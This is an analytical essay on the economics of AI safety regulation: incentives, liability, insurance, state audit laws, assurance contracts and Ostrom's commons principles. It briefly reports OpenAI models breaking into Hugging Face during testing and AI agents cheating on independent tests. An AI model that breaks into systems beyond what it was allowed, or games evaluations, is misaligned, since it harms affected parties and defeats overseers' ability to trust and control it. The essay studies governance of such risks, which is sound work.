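Many critics suspect that the leading developers ask for regulation because it would hurt smaller rivals more. Sacks called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, the consultant Eric Miller argues that only rich companies can afford independent testing, that a ten-person start-up cannot staff a compliance department, and that restrictions on open-weight models would push their users to pay companies like Anthropic. He compares this to makers of patented drugs designing an approval process so costly that generic versions never reach the market.

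Karpf wants much tougher regulation than Miller does, but he shares the suspicion. He thinks Amodei is sincere but notes that the rules Amodei favours would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. Trump instead asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. Trump and Sacks cannot both be right about the effect, since rules that bankrupted the leading companies would not protect them.

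Amodei comes closest to a reply in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June. He proposes mandatory outside testing only for models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government could block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that speeds up those dangers, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Either a public agency or competing private testers under government inspection could do the testing.

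The threshold addresses much of Miller's point about start-ups. If testing cost $2 million per model, it would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $10 million run, which a well-chosen threshold would exempt. The threshold does not address his point about open-weight developers, which may train large models without earning much from them. A government could pay for their tests, giving them a way to comply. The money would displace little private spending if these developers had not planned to test so thoroughly themselves.

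### When a rule makes private effort easier

Public money can crowd out private money when it pays for the same work. A legal requirement can instead lead developers to spend more, because being careful no longer puts them at a disadvantage. In the earlier race example, both developers skipped safety work that would have brought each a gain of 1, because a developer that did the work alone would lose 3 in business to its rival. Now suppose the law fines a developer 2.5 for skipping the work.

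| | Rival does the work | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer does the work** | 1 | −2 |
| **Developer skips it** | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Each developer is now better off doing the work, whatever its rival does, so both do it. Each gains 1 and avoids the fine, and the government pays only for enforcement.

Auditors could benefit in the same way. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by someone at an audit firm, argues that rules setting a minimum standard for auditors would stop careless ones from undercutting thorough ones. If a thorough audit takes two months and a superficial one takes a week, a company that only needs a signature will choose the superficial one. Karpf similarly notes that the supervisors inside banks, whom Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators, are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

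Private effort can also improve the law. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need, and he says Anthropic at first supported only transparency rules because nobody yet knew which tests would be useful. Developers and evaluators who try out tests voluntarily give legislators better tests to require, though someone without a stake in the results should check which ones work.

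This mutual support makes it harder to judge the charge that regulation protects incumbents. As Karpf says, a careful company gains when the law makes its rivals adopt its practices, but part of that gain comes from removing a disadvantage it had accepted for everyone's benefit. The rule becomes a barrier to competition when it keeps out a developer that could have been equally safe at a lower cost. That developer would be free to find a cheaper way to pass a required test, but not if the law made it copy Anthropic's procedures.

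## Rewards and penalties that make contributing pay

The fine of 2.5 in the race example changes both developers' choices because only a developer that skips the safety work pays it. In Olson's terms, it is a selective incentive, which large groups need before they will act.

Olson found that the organisations behind large American lobbies usually also supplied something besides lobbying. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and their dues also paid for lobbying on behalf of every doctor. Trade unions relied more on compulsion, making membership a condition of the job. In small groups, members can also reward each other with respect or punish each other with disapproval.

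### How large an incentive must be

A selective incentive works only if someone can withhold it from actors that don't contribute and it is worth more to an actor than what that actor loses on balance by contributing.

Suppose a safety measure costs a firm $500 million and returns $50 million to it through more reliable products, for a net cost of $450 million. A reward just above $450 million would be enough if it reached every firm that adopted the measure and no others. But an auditor has to judge which firms have adopted it and will make mistakes. If contributors pass the audit 95% of the time and non-contributors pass 20% of the time, adopting the measure raises a firm's chance of the reward by only 75 percentage points. The reward R must therefore satisfy

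(0.95 − 0.20) × R ≥ 500 − 50

so it has to be at least $600 million.

| Contributors that pass | Non-contributors that pass | Smallest sufficient reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $450 million |
| 95% | 20% | $600 million |
| 95% | 50% | $1 billion |
| 95% | 80% | $3 billion |

A penalty of the same size for failing the audit gives a firm the same reason to adopt the measure, but it costs the government much less. Firms prefer the reward because each contributing firm would receive an average of $570 million under it, whereas under the penalty each would pay an average of $30 million for audits it failed by mistake.

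### Liability for harm

A court that makes a careless developer compensate its victims penalises only that developer. Suppose the $500 million measure lowers the chance of an accident that would do $200 billion of damage from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $1 billion of harm on average, so a developer that expected to pay for all of the damage would adopt it. If victims won compensation only 40% of the time, the measure would save the developer an average of $400 million in compensation. Adding the $50 million from better products brings the total to $450 million, which is still less than the measure costs.

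Liability also has less effect on poorer developers. A developer worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, so the measure saves it at most $250 million in damages. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it does "judgment-proof". This limit on liability is a serious flaw for a weakest-link task, because the developer with the least to lose may also be the least careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that a company may take less care if it expects the government to bail it out.

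The incentive to take care also depends on which liability rule courts apply. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as wanting companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. Under such a rule, a careful developer owes nothing after an accident. In the example, adopting the measure would save a developer the full $2 billion in expected liability, as long as courts could tell careful developers from careless ones. Nobody yet knows what courts will consider reasonable care for a frontier developer. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents could begin to settle this.

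Both Amodei and thezvi think liability is necessary but insufficient. Compensation also comes too late to help if the accident is an irreversible catastrophe.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. A developer with little money would then have to pay for the risk in advance. Insurers can inspect developers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and fund safety research.

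However, insurance can make a developer less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. It predicts the largest gains for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers, because developers already lose business over faulty products.

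The premium discount depends on how much damage the policy covers. If the safety measure lowers the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, a policy that pays out $10 billion should cost about $50 million for a developer that adopts the measure and about $100 million for one that doesn't. The $50 million discount is far below the measure's $450 million net cost. The policy would have to cover $90 billion for the discount to offset that cost, even if the insurer could perfectly distinguish developers that adopt the measure from those that don't.

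The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory for American nuclear reactor operators. Each operator must buy private cover. Since a 1975 amendment, operators must also contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any reactor costs more than that cover. The pool gives operators a reason to care about each other's safety, but the law also limits their total liability, which weakens the incentive.

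Cristian Trout's insurance paper recommends a narrow mandate that covers catastrophes and leads the major developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one owned by its policyholders. A single insurer would have less reason to underprice the risk to win customers, as insurers in other industries have done. Trout would not let a developer insure itself through its own subsidiary. He works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the paper. His proposal would still depend on estimates of catastrophic risk, and experts disagree enormously about those.

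### Government contracts and public computing power

A government can refuse to buy from developers that fail an audit. The United States does something similar for cloud computing through FedRAMP, a programme that sets security standards for services used by federal agencies. Independent assessors, usually paid by the cloud companies, do much of the checking.

If a developer keeps a fifth of its revenue from government contracts as profit, a $600 million reward requires $3 billion of contracts. Such a reward could influence a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon, but it would not affect a foreign developer that gives its models away. Agencies that want the most capable model may also press for an exception when its developer fails the audit.

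Another possible reward is computing time. Since 2024, the pilot of America's National AI Research Resource has given researchers access to computing power they could not otherwise afford, though it was designed to support research, not to reward careful developers. Attaching safety conditions to such access could influence universities and start-ups. The largest developers, which already spend heavily on computing, would gain less. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent about $6 billion on it in the first half of 2026. Recipients could also use the computing time to build more dangerous models, so the government would need to check how they used it.

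### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union offers developers easier oversight in return for specific commitments. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code that summer, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

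The AI Act lets signatories use the code to show that they comply with the law, while other developers must show this another way. The Commission has promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and said that other companies may face more requests for information. It can also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

A general-purpose AI developer that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, the penalty needed in the audit example. But refusing to sign the code does not itself break the Act, so Meta could avoid the fine by complying in its own way. The reward for signing is therefore mostly less paperwork and more legal certainty, which is unlikely to justify a $500 million safety measure that the Act does not already require.

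### Audits in California and Illinois

Three state laws enacted in 2026 deal with AI audits, but none gives a developer that passes one a large reward.

| Law | Does it require developers to have audits? | What a compliant developer gains |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Evidence it can use if someone sues it |
| California AB 1405 | No | No specific benefit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | It avoids fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

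**California's SB 813** has the state designate expert auditors, called independent verification organisations, under rules due by January 2028. Hiring one is voluntary, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The final law offers much less than an early draft, which would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by certified models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, analysed in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*, provided for audits against an "advanced safety standard", which the final law also omits.

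Immunity would have been a large selective incentive, worth as much as the damages a developer expected to pay. It would also have been dangerous if the certifier was lenient. If careless developers passed 80% of the time, most would escape liability without improving anything. Legislators had reason to drop immunity, but they added little to replace it. BSA, a software industry group, objected that the bill could make California diverge from international standards, which would add to the cost of seeking an audit there.

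**California's AB 1405** regulates AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell a state-required audit of AI systems without joining a public registry, which auditors' fees will fund. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would have extended that ban for 12 months after the audit. Better auditors would pass fewer careless developers, so a smaller reward for passing would be enough to make safety work worthwhile, but the law's official summary mentions no such reward.

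**Illinois's SB 315** is the only one of the three laws that requires developers to be audited. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and a summary of each audit, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say the audits make it go significantly further than California's and New York's laws.

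The fines are tiny compared with the cost of serious safety work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* caps the first fine at $1 million, while the example requires a penalty of $600 million. A $2 million audit would cost more than the first fine for skipping it. Complying with the law also doesn't protect a developer from other lawsuits. A developer could satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a federal one, but only if the federal law was at least equivalent.

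The law also fines developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework for California's transparency law that is separate from its own policy. He suspects an unwilling company could game any required risk report without much difficulty.

Publicity may be a stronger incentive than the fines, because customers and job candidates can read the published audit summaries. Companies also gain if the law binds their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald.

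Illinois lets companies choose their auditors. It bars financial ties between the two and payment that depends on the result, but an auditor still knows it could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, which would reduce this pressure. The proposal would also let the government block a model's release. For a developer that has spent billions on the model, that would be a far larger penalty than any fine in Illinois.

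### Waiting periods backed by law

Amodei has proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. This would reduce the reward for rushing. But if every developer waited equally long, none would gain anything extra from being careful.

An agency could turn the wait into a selective incentive by making it 60 days for developers that pass an audit and 90 days for the others. In the earlier example, the 30-day difference would be enough if each day of earlier use were worth at least $20 million to the developer. Amodei's proposal already allows a qualified agency to extend the wait, and that extension could serve as the penalty.

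Drug regulation offers a precedent for rewarding companies with time rather than money. In the United States, a company that wins approval for a drug against certain neglected diseases can receive a voucher that cuts the target review time for another drug from ten months to six. Companies have sold these vouchers for as much as $350 million.

Enforcement is harder for AI, because a company can use a new model in its own research without outsiders knowing. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for restricting releases but not development, as regulators do with new drugs. That would be easier to check, but it would not cover dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while they were still being tested.

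A delay may also be too weak a remedy. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Rewarding careful developers by letting them build a system a month sooner makes little sense if the system is too dangerous to build at all.

### Recruits, customers and the "Race to the Top"

Some selective incentives don't require government action. Amodei calls his strategy for creating such incentives a "Race to the Top". It relies mainly on recruits telling rival companies why they chose Anthropic, and he writes that customers and news coverage sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks the strategy can work to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead.

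If each person who joined because of the safety measure were worth $2 million more to the company than the next-best candidate, 225 such recruits would cover the measure's net cost of $450 million. This recruiting advantage disappears once every rival has adopted the measure, because recruits can then find it anywhere. But a company that dropped the measure would risk losing those recruits, and that penalty can still give it a reason to keep the measure.

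Recruits and customers can only respond to the practices they can see. They can compare published safety policies, but they know much less about how well a company guards its model weights. Companies therefore have more reason to adopt visibly responsible practices than equally useful ones that outsiders would never notice.

thezvi worries that candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could give its rivals a false impression of how much it matters. He also doubts the benefit of a strategy in which Anthropic races to build superintelligence in order to set a good example. The strategy can spread a practice through the industry, but only if that practice is good enough for recruits to care about and cheap enough for rivals to copy.

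In 2025 Amodei argued that the law might need to make companies disclose their safety practices, because their incentives to do so voluntarily might not last as models became more powerful (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

### Promises that bind only if others sign

A developer that would gladly contribute with others may hold back for fear of contributing alone. Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate: little to lose by contributing alone, high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little to gain by cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats.

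An assurance contract removes the risk of working alone because it binds the signatories only if enough others sign. In the original two-developer example, a developer loses 2 by working alone, but each gains 2 if both work. If A signs and B refuses, A has no obligation and so loses nothing. If both sign, both must work, so neither can lose by signing.

The number of signatures a contract needs to take effect determines whether developers can free-ride on it. Suppose ten developers can each contribute 1 unit, and every unit gives each of them a benefit of 0.2. If the contract takes effect with eight signatures, each signatory gains a net 0.6, while an outsider gains 1.6 without contributing, so each developer will hope that eight others sign. If all ten must sign, nobody can free-ride and each gains a net 1, but any one of them can block the agreement.

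The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows how serious that weakness can be. It opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several have not. An AI contract that required every developer's signature could be blocked in the same way by a new company, or by one that thought the danger was small.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds an assurance contract to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Developers promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from winning the race, but only if every competitor makes the same promise. Each developer then has less to fear from losing, because a winning rival would keep less of the profits.

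To the model's measure of enmity between developers, e, Bova and colleagues add a second one, d, for how bad a developer considers the winner's profits going to the chosen causes. It uses the same scale, on which 1 is as bad as a disaster. With the contract, developers behave as if their enmity were

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τ × d)

The table gives the results for five developers that know each other's capabilities, with e at 0.5, d at 0.4 and µ, the importance of capability, at 2. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and keeps everything, and 0 if there is a disaster.

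| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Average payoff to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 0.33 |
| Half | 32% | 0.41 |
| All | 0% | 0.60 |

Developers gain from giving away the whole prize here because doing so makes them safe enough to survive, and they still value the causes that receive it. They are better off with the full pledge than without a contract if d is below about 0.67. With only two developers, the race is less dangerous, and d must be below about 0.42. Bova and colleagues likewise found that joining is worthwhile more often when the race is more dangerous.

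The contract might be hard to enforce once a developer had transformative AI. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a developer might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the profits. American developers would probably also need antitrust relief to sign a pledge to pause together.

### What states can offer or withhold

States cannot exclude a careless country from the safety that others provide, so they have to use trade, technology or money to influence it. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this successfully. It made staying out costly by restricting trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from 1990 a fund made joining affordable for poorer countries by helping them pay to replace those chemicals.

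In AI, a government could reward cooperation with advanced chips, access to its best models, joint testing or entry to its market. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that stronger controls on chip exports to China would improve America's position in negotiating an AI treaty. This is plausible, but the controls reward restraint only if the United States is willing to relax them when China cooperates. Amodei supports the controls as a way to preserve America's lead, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Controls that stayed in place whatever China did might slow its developers, but they would give China no reason to slow down voluntarily.

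Access to models raises the same problem. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns (Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). The order showed that a government can quickly withdraw valuable access. But because the order set no safety condition, no other country could regain access by improving its safety.

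Rewarding a rival can also be dangerous. If a rival received chips in return for a slowdown and the agreement failed, it could use them to train a more powerful model. Remote access to computers in the seller's country is safer, because the seller can monitor how they are used and cut off access. Access to a closed model is safer still, but it may be worth little if an open-weight model will match it within months.

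### Who pays for the incentives

Someone has to pay for audits, prosecute violators and persuade legislators to pass the law. Everyone protected by the incentives benefits from this work, so each can again leave it to others. Economists call this second-order free-riding.

Funding enforcement can be a much easier problem to solve than funding the measures being enforced. Suppose five developers would each adopt the $500 million measure if they expected a large enough penalty for skipping it. Together they would spend $2.5 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm. If the audits and courts cost $100 million to run, a country that would suffer 4% of the harm has reason to enforce the rule alone, because it would avoid $200 million of harm. It would not have paid $2.5 billion for the measures. A country that would suffer only 1% would avoid $50 million of harm, which is less than the cost of enforcement,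 so it would leave enforcement to someone else.

Illinois makes large frontier developers share the cost of administering its AI law. If the law makes models safer, people in other states and abroad also benefit, but the Illinois attorney general has to bring the lawsuits to enforce it. Private lawsuits could do some of this work, but the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar them. California's law does not expressly bar them, and it lets covered employees sue over retaliation, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

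Enforcers also need reliable tests before they can base rewards or penalties on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed regulatory framework for imposing obligations, including tests for severe risks, that depend on unstated prerequisites. If nobody pays to develop those tests, auditors will pass too many careless developers, and the penalty needed to deter carelessness will rise.

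Passing a federal law takes work too. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but each voter gains little by campaigning for them. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so even if every Democrat voted for a bill that Trump opposed, it would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 more senators.

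The enforcer also needs incentives to use its power fairly. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, as objecting that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold a "kill switch" over AI. An agency might favour companies that can afford large legal teams, or punish a company for political reasons. Courts and published standards can limit such abuses, but they also cost money.

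A country that penalizes another usually bears part of the loss itself. Suppose three countries each sell $10 billion of chip-making equipment a year to a country that is developing AI recklessly. If all three stop, that country must slow down. But each seller would lose its profits from those sales, so each would prefer that the other two stop while it keeps selling. One country that continues to sell may be enough to defeat the embargo.

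## Self-regulation by developers and the rules that sustain shared resources

Villages that share a fishery or an irrigation canal also need someone to catch and punish cheats, and many have managed this without a government or a private owner. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made this finding famous in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries. As with public goods, it is hard to keep people from using them, but one person's use leaves less for the others.

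Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users would ruin a shared resource unless the state or a private owner took it over. Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies and found many communities that had written and enforced their own rules for generations. The rules varied too much to copy from one place to another, so she described eight broader features that the long-lasting systems tended to share.

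### Ostrom's eight principles and how well they hold

Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked these principles against 91 studies by other researchers. They rated each study from 1 (strongly against the principles) to 5 (strongly in favour), and the average was 3.73. Much of the criticism came from nine purely theoretical studies, which had a median score of 2.

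They also examined 77 cases of communities managing forests, fisheries, pastures or water, and recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had succeeded. They split three of the principles in two. The totals in the table differ because many cases lacked information on some principles.

| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
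| It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2. Fitting rules: the rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| What users get is in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Shared decisions: most people under the rules can help change them | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| 4. Monitoring: someone checks the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
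| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions: penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Disputes: users can settle them quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Right to organise: outside authorities let users make rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Nesting: small bodies work within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Every principle was associated with success, and the association was most consistent for monitors who answered to the users. The cases do not prove that the principles cause success, because a community that already works well together may find it easier to appoint monitors. The condition of a resource can also affect whether its users appoint monitors. A study of 95 Indian forests found more guards where the forest was in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired them once they saw it declining.

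Cox and colleagues studied only communities, so they could not say whether the principles hold on a larger scale. They thought several plausibly would, including settling disputes quickly and matching members' benefits to their contributions. They also expected common-pool resources and public goods to need different arrangements, which matters for AI because safety is mostly a public good.

### What AI developers share

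Public trust is the shared resource of AI developers that most resembles a fishery, because one company's accident uses it up for all of them. King and Lenox called this a "reputational" commons in their study of the chemical industry, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns of an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, that would damage every developer's reputation. Developers also share freedom from harsh regulation, which they tend to lose when they lose public trust. Firms organise to protect both. Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

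The comparison between AI developers and a fishing village is limited because everyone, not just developers, shares the benefits of a stable world. Fishermen who overfish bear much more of the resulting loss themselves than developers who cause an accident. Suppose an accident at one of five developers would lose the industry 100 through reduced trust, or 20 for each developer, and do 400 of harm to outsiders. A precaution costing 30 would prevent it. The developer would not spend 30 to avoid its own loss of 20, but the five together would avoid a loss of 100, so they have reason to agree on a rule requiring the precaution. If the precaution cost 150, even perfectly organised developers would refuse it, although it would prevent 500 of total harm.

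King and Lenox also noticed that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem. If a publicity campaign costing 10 would preserve the same trust as the precaution, the five developers would gain 90 from the campaign and only 70 from the precaution. Outsiders would still lose 400 if the developers chose the campaign.

Fishing villages also protect their waters mainly by excluding outsiders' boats. But AI developers cannot stop a new company from training a model, and they will share the blame if the model causes an accident.

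A village that shares a resource can learn from a bad season, but nobody can learn from a disaster that humanity never recovers from, as Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The rules against such a disaster therefore have to work the first time. Developers were poorly prepared for this in 2025. That summer, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven companies on their readiness to manage existential risks, and the highest grade was a D, for Anthropic (reproduced in Grey and Segerie, 2025).

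### Members, rules and decisions

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several frontier developers founded in 2023, is one of the two voluntary arrangements that come closest to self-government among these companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum publishes technical reports and runs an AI Safety Fund that pays for independent research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement that lets members share safety information.

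The other is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*) and four more joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all in extreme cases.

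**Boundaries** are absent because the Forum defines its own membership but cannot stop non-members from using up the public's trust. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but does not belong to the Forum, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have neither signed nor joined.

**Fitting rules** are partly in place. Each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds, so it can fit them to its models. But developers do not benefit in proportion to what they contribute, since those that pay nothing can use the research the AI Safety Fund supports. The fund is also small. It started in 2023 with a little over $10 million from Forum members and philanthropists, less than 2% of what donors gave to AI safety in 2025.

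The developers take part in **shared decisions** by writing their own frameworks and helping to shape the Forum's reports. In a village, the people bound by the rules are mostly those who would suffer if the rules failed, but the people who would suffer most from an AI accident have almost no say in the frameworks or the reports.

### Who checks on developers

Monitoring of AI developers is partly in place and has improved since 2024. The communities Ostrom studied could often monitor their members with little effort. In one Peruvian irrigation system, farmers watered one section of land at a time, so everyone could see who was taking water. AI training runs are harder to monitor because they happen inside closed data centres, where rivals can't see them.

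Of the Seoul promises, the one to publish a framework was the easiest to check. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks that companies had published by then, using standards adapted from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without inventing new methods. Low scores are partly to be expected in such a young field. The more serious problem is that many promises were too vague for anyone to tell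 whether a company had kept them, and giving inspectors more access would not fix this.

Forum members seem to keep their promises better than other companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of pledges. The six Forum members averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The Forum may have helped, since it publishes guidance on carrying out such pledges. But the scores do not show that joining it made any company more careful, because all six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, and the other ten include firms like Adobe and Salesforce that are not frontier developers.

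Written policies also show little about how companies behave. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) noted that outsiders often could not tell whether companies followed their own frameworks, and that only a few, notably Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning outside reviews. The evaluators who began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 are a clear improvement.

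However, these evaluators depend on the company they are checking. Two forests in Nepal show why this could matter. In one, local households hired, paid and supervised two guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers did not supervise them, and people had begun to take too much timber by the end of the study. AI evaluators would be more like the first forest's guards if all the developers paid them jointly and they reported on each developer to the others.

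Karpf compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He cites another critic's complaint that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. The comparison is harsh because Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though METR has no power to make the company act on them.

Tests of finished models need less cooperation. In December 2026, independent testers found that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than rivals' agents, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Such tests let customers tell careful companies from careless ones, at least for faults that show up in the product.

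### What happens when a developer breaks its word

Self-regulation by developers lacks graduated sanctions. The Seoul commitments set no penalty for breaking them, and the eight companies that published nothing remained signatories. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, a change that was hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it could not control. The company faced public criticism, but no sanction that the signatories had agreed on in advance.

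The Forum has not publicly described any penalties for its members, and Felstead found very few public details even about how its information-sharing works. Graduated penalties could start with a private warning, followed by a notice to all members, a public notice, the loss of shared information and finally expulsion. Small first steps matter because members will hesitate to expel a company whose cooperation they still need.

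Sanctions need to be enforced to be effective. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties for misusing their forests, but only the one that strictly enforced them managed its forest well. Some researchers argue that a close community hardly needs penalties. In a Zimbabwean district, villagers preferred to spend their time reaching consensus, and ties of family, church and savings club held them together. AI researchers also know each other well, but their employers are competing for hundreds of billions of dollars, so social ties may not be enough to replace penalties.

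Neither arrangement fully meets Ostrom's other three principles. Neither has a public procedure for settling disputes over whether a company has kept its word. The right to organise is partly secure, because governments sponsored the Seoul commitments, but antitrust law limits what companies can agree to. Nesting is also partial. Company frameworks sit beneath the Seoul commitments and, in some places, beneath laws like the EU's AI Act, but the summits have no permanent staff to follow up on promises, because each host government provides its own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a permanent secretariat to do this follow-up.

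### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. By December, American nuclear operators had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO inspects and rates each plant, using teams that include staff from other operators. It normally keeps the reports confidential, but the chief executives learn each other's ratings, so a poorly run company is embarrassed in front of its peers. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

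The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant, backs up INPO. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of an operator. The NRC then did its own inspection, and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Rees concluded that INPO greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because every American operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. Peer review also missed some dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

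### Chemical companies without sanctions

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. It had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but set no targets for emissions.

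Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association once a year. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

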